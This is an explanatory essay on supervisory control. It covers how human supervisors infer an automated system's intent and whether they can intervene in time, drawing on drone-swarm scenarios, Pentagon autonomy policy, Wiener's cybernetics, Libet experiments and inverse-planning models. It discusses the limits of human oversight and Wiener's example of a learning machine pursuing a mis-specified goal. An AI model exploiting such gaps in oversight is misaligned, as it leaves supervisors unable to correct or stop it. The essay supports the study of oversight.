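# How human supervisors infer what an automated system intends, and whether they can intervene in time

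## What a supervisor has to know, and the two main forms of supervision

In supervisory control, a person gives an automated system a task, watches the system carry it out and steps in if something goes wrong. This is the role of airline pilots for much of a flight, and of control-room staff in power stations, safety drivers in self-driving cars and, more recently, people who oversee AI agents. Someone who steers a machine by hand knows what each movement is for, but a supervisor has to work that out from the machine's behaviour, displays or statements, and may not manage to before the machine acts.

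Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article on American weapons policy, describes an army brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover, and the article asks whether the drones may now hunt for them one at a time. Now suppose a supervisor is watching on a screen and can press a button to call the drones off. One drone leaves the others and heads for a line of trees. It may be following a tank from the original formation, it may have locked on to another vehicle that nobody approved as a target, or its navigation may have failed. The turn looks the same on the screen in all three cases. Pressing the button could stop a legitimate attack, but the drone might strike while the supervisor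 waits to find out.

### From operator to supervisor

The person at that screen is a supervisor. Supervisors watch a system that issues its own commands, and they can approve, stop or redirect it. An operator, such as the pilot of a radio-controlled aircraft, issues the commands personally. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on undersea robots in the 1970s, divided the supervisor's job into five steps: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn.

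Someone who sends an underwater vehicle to inspect a pipeline first plans the job, deciding which stretch of pipe to cover and what the vehicle must avoid. They then teach the vehicle by turning the plan into instructions its computer can execute. Once the vehicle is moving, they continuously monitor it for failures and departures from the plan. They intervene when the job is done or has gone wrong, either by taking the controls or by giving new instructions. An intervention usually leads back to teaching. Afterwards, they learn from the record to improve the next plan.

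An operator also plans and checks, but does so while giving the commands. A driver who feels the car drift knows at once that something is wrong, because they didn't steer that way. A supervisor who sees the same drift has to work out where the system was steering before they can tell whether the drift is an error.

In Sheridan's scheme, the supervisor should already know the answer from planning and teaching. But many supervisors did neither. A safety driver did not write the car's software, and a night-shift controller may inherit a mission that a colleague set up in the afternoon. These supervisors start at the monitoring step and have to rely on the displays and handover notes.

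### Three levels of machine intent

Machine intent is the goal or plan that a machine's behaviour currently serves. A machine can have intent in this sense without having a mind. For example, when an autopilot is climbing to its set altitude, its intent is to reach that altitude.

The word can refer to any of three levels. The objective is what the builders designed the system to pursue, or what somebody has told it to pursue. For the swarm, the objective is to destroy one tank formation. The current goal is what the system is doing now to achieve that objective, such as searching a valley or tracking one vehicle. In aircraft and cars, the current goal is often called the mode. The next action is the movement or command about to come, such as a turn or a dive.

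A supervisor can know one of these without knowing the others. The officer who typed in the swarm's orders knows the objective, but not necessarily the intermediate goals, which the software worked out on its own. A mode display may show the current goal ("search") but not which way the machine will go next. If a machine asks permission for each step, the supervisor knows its next action but can still approve a turn to the north-east without knowing what the turn is for. The controller on the night shift may know both the mode and the next manoeuvre but have only a vague notion of what the afternoon's planner wanted.

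The remedy depends on which level has gone wrong. If the drone is pursuing the right tank but is about to fly into a hillside, a small correction is enough. If it is tracking the wrong vehicle, the supervisor has to redirect it. If the orders were a mistake, every drone in the swarm is a problem, including those behaving as expected. To choose the right remedy, the supervisor also has to know what the stop control will do and how much time remains before the harm can no longer be prevented, known as the time budget.

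### In, on and out of the loop

Most discussions of supervision sort systems into three types. A human-in-the-loop system waits for a person's approval before it acts. A human-on-the-loop system acts unless a supervisor stops it. A human-out-of-the-loop system acts without approval, and no supervisor can stop it. The first two are the main forms of supervision. The practical difference between them is that when the supervisor does nothing, perhaps because they are still trying to understand what they are looking at, the first system waits and the second acts.

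The idea of the loop comes from control engineering. A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heater and reads the temperature again, so information travels one way and commands travel back. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) points to a drawing by Sheridan and his co-workers as possibly one of the earliest to put a person into such a loop. In the drawing, a robot's sensors and actuators form a loop that runs by itself, and a longer loop includes a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the robot. The phrase "on the loop" arose as automation spread through military, aviation and vehicle systems, and it usually means that a person could intervene but does not have to. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, "out of the loop" can also describe a person who is still nominally in charge but has lost track of what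 is going on (a loss of situation awareness).

The terms have had their most demanding use in weapons policy, where the most commonly cited text is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 directive. It classes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon does the same, but its design lets operators step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the revision had dropped "human" from the 2012 version's "human operator". The change makes little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person who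 operates a platform or weapon system, a definition that also covers supervisors.

Just Security matches the first two loop terms to these categories, though only roughly. Common usage supplies the third match.

| Term | If the person does nothing | Nearest category in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | The machine does not act | Semi-autonomous |
| Human-on-the-loop | The machine acts | Operator-supervised autonomous |
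| Human-out-of-the-loop | The machine acts, and no supervisor can stop it | Autonomous, without operator supervision |

The directive counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because an operator picked the target, and it does not require that anyone be able to call the missile back. A weapon can require approval before launch without giving the operator a way to stop it afterwards, and the reverse is also possible.

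The same machine can fall into either category, depending on its operating rules. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". According to Just Security, the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that a person must still make the final call once the drone has found a possible target, which puts that person in the loop.

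People who work with the directive disagree about whether it requires a human in the loop. The phrase never appears in the department's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a think-tank analysis from before the 2023 revision. Horowitz, who led that revision at the Pentagon, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that officials and commentators keep citing a requirement that does not exist. But a Defense Department official quoted in NOTUS's news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* maintains that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text supports Horowitz. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is a looser standard, and sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which would be pointless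 if they were forbidden. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) likewise states that American policy does not prohibit them.

The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they defend bases, vehicles or vessels by striking materiel, meaning objects rather than people. For bases and crewed platforms, the exemption is meant for attacks that are time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defence. There is good reason for it, since a person who had to approve every shot could not keep pace with a salvo of missiles. But a supervisor also has the least time in these conditions to notice a wrong target and call off the shot, so the lighter review applies to systems whose human safeguard is probably weakest.

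The directive is more demanding about displays. They must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will, give feedback on the system's status, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. "Status" might include the current goal, though the directive does not say so. The directive also requires weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to break off or obtain further instructions. In the case of the scattered tanks, that requirement would solve the problem only if the drones' software could detect that the formation in its orders no longer exists.

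This wording may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon had already revised its separate doctrine on targeting in April. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes that doctrine as describing today's "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". According to the report, the doctrine also anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring". Initiating an action is more than approving one that a machine has proposed, so "human in the loop" does not have a fixed meaning even within one department.

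### What the labels leave out

Wilson and colleagues make the more basic complaint that the phrase "human in the loop" is used to reassure people but doesn't specify what the human can see or do. They call using it this way "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They quote a typical definition, in which human input remains in the decision process "at some level", and reasonably object that this is too vague to use.

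They argue that the phrase confuses two kinds of loop. When a friend keeps you in the loop, you receive information and normally nobody expects you to act on it. In a control loop, information comes in so that a command can go back out. A bank employee who gets a copy of every automated loan refusal is in the loop in the first sense, but may have no power to reverse any of them. A supervisor can also have control without information, as when the stop button works but the screen is blank.

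On their account, one needs to know who is involved in an arrangement, where those people sit, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any real effect. Two people supervising the drone swarm could both be described as "on the loop" even if one had live video and a button that works within a second, while the other had a symbol on a map and a radio link that drops out behind hills.

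The law can encourage this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues note that certain rights under the European Union's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so giving a person a nominal role may be enough to exempt a system from those rules.

Wilson and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and they have planned but not yet carried out the surveys and fieldwork that would test it. Their main evidence comes from a review by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with the losses in decision tasks. The review measured the quality of joint decisions, not whether someone can stop a moving machine in time. Wilson and colleagues also accept that robots have a real control loop with a place in it for a person, and they direct their criticism of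 the loop metaphor at decision systems such as those used in finance or medicine. The terms can therefore stay for vehicles and weapons, provided that nobody takes them to mean more than what the machine does by default.

### Wiener's argument about time and understanding

The idea that a supervisor may have control but lack the knowledge to use it predates most of this vocabulary. Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began by rejecting entirely the belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it and must therefore always remain open to their interference.

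Wiener argued that human understanding of a machine has to keep pace with the machine's performance to avoid disaster. He granted that people can eventually comprehend any machine they build, but this could take years or generations. The machine may finish its work long before anyone understands how it did it, when criticism is no longer of use. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its makers, because machines act much faster than people over a limited range of tasks.

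He gave the example of driving a car. By the time the driver has processed what they sense and stopped the car, it may already have hit a wall. The driver is an operator and knows exactly what they were trying to do, so the example involves only the delay of perceiving and reacting. A supervisor has that delay too, and also needs time to work out what the machine is doing.

Wiener expected the extra time to grow as machines learned. He described IBM's checkers programs, which used the record of past games to adjust the weight they gave to features of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of working and training, such a program could beat the person who had programmed it. That person knew the program's objective was to win and could watch every move, but no longer understood the strategy behind the moves. Wiener wrote that this kind of programming deprives the designer and operator of an effective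 understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions and what the "real tactical intentions" of many of its operations may be. He added that people need that understanding while the machine is still running and they can still prevent consequences that lie outside the strategy of the game.

Wiener then turned to the stop control. Human action depends on feedback, so people need both a way to change the machine's course and the information that would lead them to use it. Wiener compared lacking this information to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position. Similarly, when a machine handles its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

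Wiener illustrated this with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and is about to drown when the master returns. If the boy had needed to search his master's library for the charm that stops the broom, Wiener remarked, he might have drowned before he found it. The apprentice at least knows that he is in trouble. In Wiener's next example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier. Slow machines are therefore no protection in themselves, because the owner can find out too late even when nothing in the factory moves too fast for the eye.

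Wiener offered no measurements, and his argument omits the possibility that a supervisor could stop a machine at the first surprise, as a precaution, without understanding it. This addresses much of his worry where stopping is safe and causes little disruption. It helps less with a car in the fast lane, where a sudden halt is itself dangerous, or with the drone swarm, where a supervisor who reacted to every odd turn would never complete a mission.

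Wiener advised that when nobody can interrupt a machine in time, people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He had a reason to doubt that they would manage this. A learning machine for push-button war would have to train on war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

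## How people know their own intentions

An operator who pushes a stick to the left usually knows why without having to look for evidence. Philosophers have tried to explain how people get this knowledge, and psychologists have found cases in which people lack it without noticing. Both matter for supervision because operators lose this knowledge when an automated system acts in their place, and designers who want to make up for the loss need to understand what the operators had.

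### Plans and the intention to move

Suppose someone decides at breakfast to fly a camera drone under a bridge that afternoon to inspect the arches. They have a plan, which they can write down, describe to a colleague or put off until tomorrow. When they push the stick left at three o'clock to begin the first pass, they also have an intention to move their hand now. The plan existed for hours before this intention did. People also move without any plan, as when they scratch an itch.

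A supervisor can know the plan as well as an operator does. Anyone who set up the mission, or who reads good handover notes, knows that the drone is there to inspect the arches. The intention to move is harder to share because it forms shortly before the movement and nobody writes it down. But a machine that announced each manoeuvre in advance would give its supervisor similar knowledge.

Laboratory experiments have mostly dealt with the intention to move, because researchers can collect many finger movements in one sitting more easily than many plans. The findings may not apply to plans.

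### Anscombe's shopping list

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, argued in *Intention* (1957) that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves. One of her examples is a man working a pump to fill the water tank of a house. If someone asks what he is doing, he can answer at once. He may need to look to check that the water is arriving, but he doesn't need to watch his arm move to know what he is doing.

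Anscombe also imagined a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man's list says butter and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes down butter for that same purchase, he has to correct his record.

An operator knows the goal because they chose it, while a supervisor who starts at the monitoring step has to infer it from what the machine does. When the machine does something unexpected, the supervisor may have been wrong about its goal, whereas an operator whose aircraft turns the wrong way rarely has to ask whether they were wrong about where they wanted to go. A supervisor who planned the mission is somewhere in between, because they chose the goal but don't carry out the actions themselves.

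The philosopher Donald Davidson challenged Anscombe's view with an example. A man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies may not know whether the tenth is legible. If it is, he made ten copies intentionally without knowing it. Some of Anscombe's defenders reply that he knows he is in the process of making them, and can go over the page again if the last one comes out faint. Supervision requires only the narrower claim that people know what they are trying to do. An operator whose rudder has jammed still knows that he is trying to turn left.

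### What the motor system contributes

Anscombe did not offer a mechanism. Neuroscience has a partial one, which depends on the efference copy, the nervous system's internal copy of a movement command.

When someone reaches for a lever, the brain sends a command to the arm muscles and a copy of it to circuits that predict how the movement should look and feel. As the arm moves, the brain compares this prediction with signals from the eyes, skin and joints. If they match, the person experiences the movement as their own and pays little attention to the sensations. A mismatch suggests that the movement has failed or that something else has pushed the arm.

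Readers can try a version of this by pressing lightly on the outer corner of one eye, through the lid, which makes the scene appear to jump. The scene appears to stay still when they look from left to right, although the image moves across the retina in both cases. When the eye muscles move the eye, the brain can use the copy of their command to allow for the shift, but pushing the eye with a fingertip involves no command to those muscles.

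The same mechanism may explain why people cannot tickle themselves. In *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019) describe the standard account, in which the brain predicts the touch and partly cancels it. They add that researchers still dispute this account, because the relevant neurons may already be active in preparation, so that the touch adds less. The effect also weakens as feedback is delayed, but delays beyond about 200 milliseconds (ms) do not weaken it further. A drone operator using a slow radio link may therefore benefit less from comparing predicted and actual feedback than a pilot in a cockpit.

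A supervisor's brain does not command the machine's movements, so it has no efference copy of them. If the supervisor presses a stop button, the efference copy helps predict how the button will feel, but they have to predict the machine's response from what they know about the machine. The operator's advantage here is limited to movement. An efference copy can help a driver tell that a swerve did not come from their own hands, but it contains no information about why they were driving to town.

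People keep some of this advantage when they are only watching. Günther Knoblich and Rüdiger Flach (2001) filmed people throwing darts and later showed them clips of their own and other people's throws. The viewers predicted where on the board each dart would land, and did better with their own throws. In a related 2002 experiment, Knoblich and other colleagues showed people part of a pen movement and asked whether another stroke would follow. People again did better with their own movements.

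The viewers in these experiments were not throwing or writing as they watched, so they had no current efference copy to rely on. Their advantage probably came from following the movement with the same motor system that had produced it. If so, a supervisor should get some of this advantage with a machine that moves much as they would, but little with one that moves in ways no human does.

### Libet's clock

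Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, tried to measure when the intention to move arises. Each participant watched a spot of light circle a small round screen like the second hand of a clock, but once every 2.56 seconds. After one full turn, they flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

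Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscles became active. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that builds up before people make a movement at a time they choose. The researchers averaged the brain signal over sets of 40 movements. They tested six students but could use data from only five, because one student's recordings were poor.

The participants timed their wish to move at about 200 ms before their muscles became active. In series where all 40 movements were spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 550 ms before the movement, or roughly 350 ms before the reported intention. In series where participants said they had planned some of the movements, it began about a second before the movement. They had no trouble distinguishing this planning from the urge to move, which supports treating plans and intentions as distinct.

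Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain begins to prepare even a spontaneous act before the person is aware of intending it. Many writers have since taken this as evidence against free will. The 200 ms between awareness and movement is more useful for comparing operators with supervisors, because it suggests that people know of their own movement slightly before anyone watching could see it.

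To check the accuracy of that number, the researchers gave participants faint pulses on the hand at random moments and asked them to time these in the same way. The average answer was about 50 ms too early, and correcting for this would put the intention about 150 ms before the movement. Participants also timed their own movement about 85 ms before their muscles became active. The researchers suggested that this awareness of moving came from the outgoing command rather than from the feeling of the hand moving. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* raises the possibility that the awareness of deciding to act also comes from the brain's predictions about the coming movement. If so, the efference copy would explain part of what Anscombe had described.

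Nearly four decades later, *A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants. The pattern was largely the same, but the times differed. On average, people reported being aware of the movement just after it began rather than just before.

| Average time | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reported intention to move | 204 ms before movement | 122 ms before movement (33 studies) |
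| Reported awareness of moving | 86 ms before movement | 13 ms after movement (33 studies) |
| Start of brain signal | 343 ms before intention, in most spontaneous series | 479 ms before intention (6 studies) |

The experiment is famous for the gap it found between brain signal and intention, but only six studies measured that gap. Braun and colleagues estimate that the true gap in a comparable study could be anywhere from 116 to 842 ms.

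### Objections to the clock and the brain signal

The clock method requires people to match a mental event to the position of a moving spot, and small changes in procedure alter their answers. In the meta-analysis, participants who answered with a mouse or keyboard placed the intention 131 ms before the movement, while those who answered aloud placed it 56 ms before. Braun and colleagues also describe experiments in which the order of the questions mattered. People who had first practised reporting when they moved gave answers like those of Libet's participants. People who began by reporting their intentions put the intention and the movement at almost the same time, which would be odd if they were simply reporting when an inner event occurred.

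Guggisberg and Mottaz (2013), in *Timing and awareness of movement decisions*, argue that awareness seems to come so late only because of the clock. In 2008, Masao Matsuhashi and Mark Hallett instead interrupted people with a tone at random moments and had them respond according to whether they were already intending to move. They estimated that the intention arose about 1.4 seconds before the movement, several times earlier than the clock suggests. However, *Probing for Intentions* warns that a probe could disturb the process it is meant to measure, for instance by speeding up the brain signals. Nobody can therefore give a reliable figure for how far ahead people know they are about to move, and designers should not base a design on the 200 ms figure.

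The brain signal has problems too. The readiness potential is hardly visible in a single movement, as *From Freedom From to Freedom To* points out, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average backwards from there. Aaron Schurger and colleagues showed in 2012 how this could produce a misleading curve. Suppose brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a person with no reason to move at any particular time moves when it crosses a threshold. Every recording then ends with a rise to the threshold, because crossing it triggered the movement. The average will show a smooth build-up even though the person made no decision when it began.

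Libet and colleagues considered a version of this idea in 1983. They replied that something must still have started the drift, and that this would be the unconscious beginning of the act. But random activity needs no starting signal, so their reply fails against Schurger's model. This doesn't show that the model is correct, and the role of the readiness potential remains in dispute. *Suppress Me if You Can*, a neurofeedback study, found no sign that people who tried to shrink their readiness potential while still moving voluntarily could do so.

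The experiment's findings may also not apply to decisions that matter. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites recent experiments in which the readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones. *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) adds that participants in these tasks form a conditional intention at the start of the session, to move when they feel like it, which shapes everything they do afterwards. On this view, the participants knew what they were going to do before the clock started and left open only the exact moment. A supervisor seldom needs to know the exact moment at which a machine will act.

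### How late people can cancel a movement

Some of Libet's participants said they had felt an urge to move and let it pass. Libet and colleagues took this to mean that people could veto a movement in the short time between the intention and the act.

Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015), in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements*, tested how late such a veto can come by having people compete against a computer. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes the set-up, in which participants earned points by pressing a button on the floor with their foot before a red light came on, and had to hold still if the light came first. At first the light came on at random. The researchers then trained the computer on recordings of each person's brain activity to recognise the readiness potential, so that it could switch on the light when it detected that the person was about to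 move.

People could still cancel if the light came on more than about 200 ms before their muscles became active. If it came on later, the muscles started anyway. *Probing for Intentions* reports that Matsuhashi and Hallett put this limit at about 130 ms. Deecke and Soekadar (2016) note in *Beyond the point of no return* that participants could alter or cancel the movement even after their muscles had begun to work. Pressing the button meant lifting the foot and then pushing down, and some people stopped in between.

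These times include seeing the red light and reacting to it. Healthy adults typically need 200 to 250 ms to stop a response after a signal, which accounts for much of the delay. Someone who changes their mind without a signal might be able to stop at a later point, though these experiments could not show this. An operator can therefore veto their own short movement in about a fifth of a second and, unlike a supervisor, does not have to work out what the action was for.

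*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which summarises the experiment, concludes that a machine that reads brain signals could act on someone's intention before their hand moves. The paper advises against triggering critical actions this way, because the person would lose the chance to reconsider. Even if the machine correctly detected what the operator was preparing to do, it could carry out an action that the operator was about to call off.

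### Do people really know their own minds?

The argument so far has assumed that people are at least roughly right about their intentions, which many psychologists doubt. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases produce a plausible theory of why someone would act that way, and that an onlooker would come up with much the same one.

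Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used a conjuring trick to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers named this choice blindness.

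The philosopher Peter Carruthers built a general theory on evidence of this kind in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011). He argues that people work out their own thoughts and intentions with the same faculty they use to work out other people's. This faculty has no direct access to a person's decisions, so it has to interpret what the person does, sees, feels, imagines and silently says to themselves. People don't notice the interpretation because it is quick and usually correct, and because it feels the same when it is wrong. If they had direct access to their own intentions, they should be able to tell when they were making one up, but the participants with the wrong photograph apparently could not.

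If Carruthers is right, operators infer their own intentions, much as a supervisor would. But on his theory they still have much better information than anyone else. They can draw on inner speech, mental images, bodily feelings and a memory of what they were doing a minute ago, while a supervisor may have only a symbol on a map.

The experiments also show less about intentions than they seem to. The shoppers were wrong about what had influenced them, but they knew which pair they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know more about their own plans than an observer does. In the photograph experiment, participants presumably knew which face they were choosing when they pointed to it, and lost track of it afterwards. The choice was between two strangers and had no consequences, so they had little reason to remember it.

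Richard Moran, another philosopher, replies that a driver asked whether they will take the next exit often has no existing intention to look up. The driver answers by deciding, and knows what they will do because they have just decided it. Carruthers can respond that the deciding happens outside the driver's awareness and that the driver interprets its results. Even so, the driver's answer tends to come true because the driver acts on it. A supervisor cannot find out what an automated car will do by deciding what it should do, unless they also command the car to do it.

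The operator therefore keeps most of the advantage that matters for control. They generally know what they are trying to do before the movement starts, have a prediction of how it should feel, and can abandon it without having to investigate first. They should be less confident about why they preferred one option to another. Choice blindness also suggests that people can fail to notice when they get something other than what they chose. A supervisor who selected one target from several similar ones might not notice if the machine pursued a different one. As a simple precaution, designers could keep the original choice visible on the display.

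### The feeling of control

People who know what they are doing usually also feel that they are the ones doing it. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency and define it as the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt. But Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several conditions in an experiment tend to rate them differently, even if the feeling was the same.

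Intentional binding is a less direct measure of the sense of agency. When people press a key and hear a tone a quarter of a second later, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together. If something moves their finger for them, the effect disappears. Researchers can also ask people to estimate the gap and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

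In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) used both measures in a flight simulator. Thirteen people with no particular flying expertise followed an aircraft on a navigation display. When another aircraft appeared on its path, the system marked it with a red circle. The participant had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. A message appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later and showed whether the participant had resolved the conflict. The participant then estimated the delay.

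The researchers then automated these steps one at a time. At the next level of automation, the computer chose the heading. At the level after that, it also set the heading, leaving the participant only to press the button. At the highest level, the computer did everything while the participant watched. After each block of nine trials, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

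With each increase in automation, participants estimated longer gaps and gave lower ratings, so both binding and the reported sense of agency weakened. The drop at the third level is the most relevant to supervision because participants were still in the loop, pressing a button to engage the computer's choice. They felt less responsible for the manoeuvre than when they had chosen or set the heading themselves.

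The study is small, and its highest level of automation is not quite comparable with the others because participants had no button to press and instead estimated the gap between a green light and a sound. The other three levels all included the same button press, so comparing them is fairer, and the estimates still differed. At the shortest delay, however, automation made no significant difference. To explain this, Berberian and colleagues suggested that binding works best at delays that suit the task. Participants also could not veto anything at the highest level, so the experiment did not test a human-on-the-loop arrangement.

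Later studies have not always found the same decline. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had 60 people follow a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected part of their error. Moderate help raised their sense of control, which began to fall only when the computer was removing more than 90% of the error. Their sense of control dropped below the level for unaided control under full automation, when the joystick did nothing. These participants kept moving the joystick throughout and saw their performance improve, whereas in the flight simulator the automation took over whole steps of the task. The secrecy may not explain the difference, because Ueda and colleagues cite earlier work in which help with a similar task raised the sense of control even when people had been told about it.

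A weak sense of agency may still be a warning sign. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022), a review of work on agency and automation, reports that people pay more attention to events they feel they control, and that when this feeling weakens, so do brain responses linked to monitoring the results of an action. But a strong sense of agency is poor evidence that someone understands what a machine is doing. In the joystick experiment, people who had not been told that the computer was helping felt more in control when it removed a third of their error than when they steered alone.

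## How a supervisor infers what a machine is trying to do

When the drone turns towards the trees, its supervisor has to work out which goal would make the turn sensible. People do this with one another all the time. Someone who sees a neighbour patting their pockets on the doorstep assumes the neighbour is looking for keys, because that would explain the patting.

Psychologists have built mathematical models of this reasoning that predict people's judgements well in simple settings. The same mathematics can be used to estimate how long the reasoning should take. But several assumptions that are usually safe to make about people are wrong for machines.

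### Bayes' rule for goals

How strongly an observer should believe in a goal depends on how well it explains the behaviour and how likely it was beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer gave the goal before seeing any of the actions. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if the machine had that goal. Multiplying the two for each possible goal and scaling the results to add up to 100% gives P(goal | actions), the probability of each goal given the actions.

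Suppose the supervisor starts out 90% sure that the drone is following an approved tank. The tank was driving away from the trees when it last appeared on the screen, so a drone that was following it would be unlikely to turn towards them. With invented numbers for the other possibilities, the calculation looks like this:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of this turn | Product | Probability after the turn |
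|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the approved tank | 90% | 10% | 0.090 | 67% |
| Following an unapproved vehicle | 8% | 50% | 0.040 | 30% |
| Navigation has failed | 2% | 20% | 0.004 | 3% |

The turn is five times as likely if the drone is targeting the wrong vehicle, so it raises the supervisor's estimate of that possibility from 8% to 30%. The approved tank is still the most likely target because it started with a much higher probability. The supervisor also has to include a navigation failure as a possible explanation, even though it is not a goal. Otherwise they would divide all the probability among explanations that assume the drone is navigating correctly.

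The likelihood is hard to estimate because nobody has statistics on how often drones turn towards trees. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people estimate it by assuming that others act more or less rationally. The observer works out what an efficient agent would do to reach each goal and treats those actions as the most probable. They call this inverse planning because it reverses ordinary planning, which works out the actions from the goal. An observer who expects the agent to be less efficient will read less into a small detour and wait for more evidence.

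### How closely the models match people

To test this idea, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a simple maze, seen from above. They told people that the dots were intelligent aliens. Each maze had three possible destinations, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each destination.

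When the wall was solid, going round it was the shortest route to both A and B, and people thought the two were about equally likely to be the dot's goal. When the wall had a gap but the dot still went round, they rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. If the dot then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds.

The model that best matched these ratings assumed that goals usually persist but occasionally change. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with people's average ratings (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.82 for a model in which the goal never changed. But a much simpler rule, that the goal is probably whatever the dot last moved towards, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, people saw more of the path and judged what the dot had been aiming for earlier. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and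 0.91 for the simpler rule.

In most cases, then, these results fit both elaborate reasoning and a habit of following the last movement. The two could be told apart in a few cases where the latest moves fitted two destinations and only the earlier path favoured one. In those cases people did use the earlier path, but they could still see it because the dot left a trail on the screen. A supervisor whose display shows only the machine's present position has to remember the path.

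Machines often act on other machines or on people, which can make their goals harder to infer. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues showed 20 adults 96 clips of a large figure and a small one in a maze with a flower and a tree. The large figure could push the small one and, in some clips, move a boulder. People judged whether the large figure was heading for the flower or the tree, or trying to help or hinder the small one.

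Inverse planning again matched people's judgements well, with a correlation of 0.83. A rival model that used only visual cues, such as distances and changes in distance, reached 0.77. The gap was much wider for telling helping from hindering, at 0.73 against 0.44, because the same push can do either, depending on where the small figure is trying to go. The cue model also transferred poorly, and its correlation fell to 0.42 when the researchers fitted it to clips in which no boulder moved and tested it on the others. A supervisor who has learned to read a machine by its habits may similarly misread it in an unfamiliar situation.

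These correlations measure how well a model predicts people's judgments, not whether those judgments are correct. In one clip, the large figure pushed the small one a single step towards a flower that the small one was about to reach anyway. People took this as strong evidence of helping. In the model, it was not strong evidence, because a helper could have saved itself the effort. The participants also had a short list of possible goals to choose from and as long as they liked to answer, and few supervisors have either advantage.

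### Why rare faults take longer to recognise

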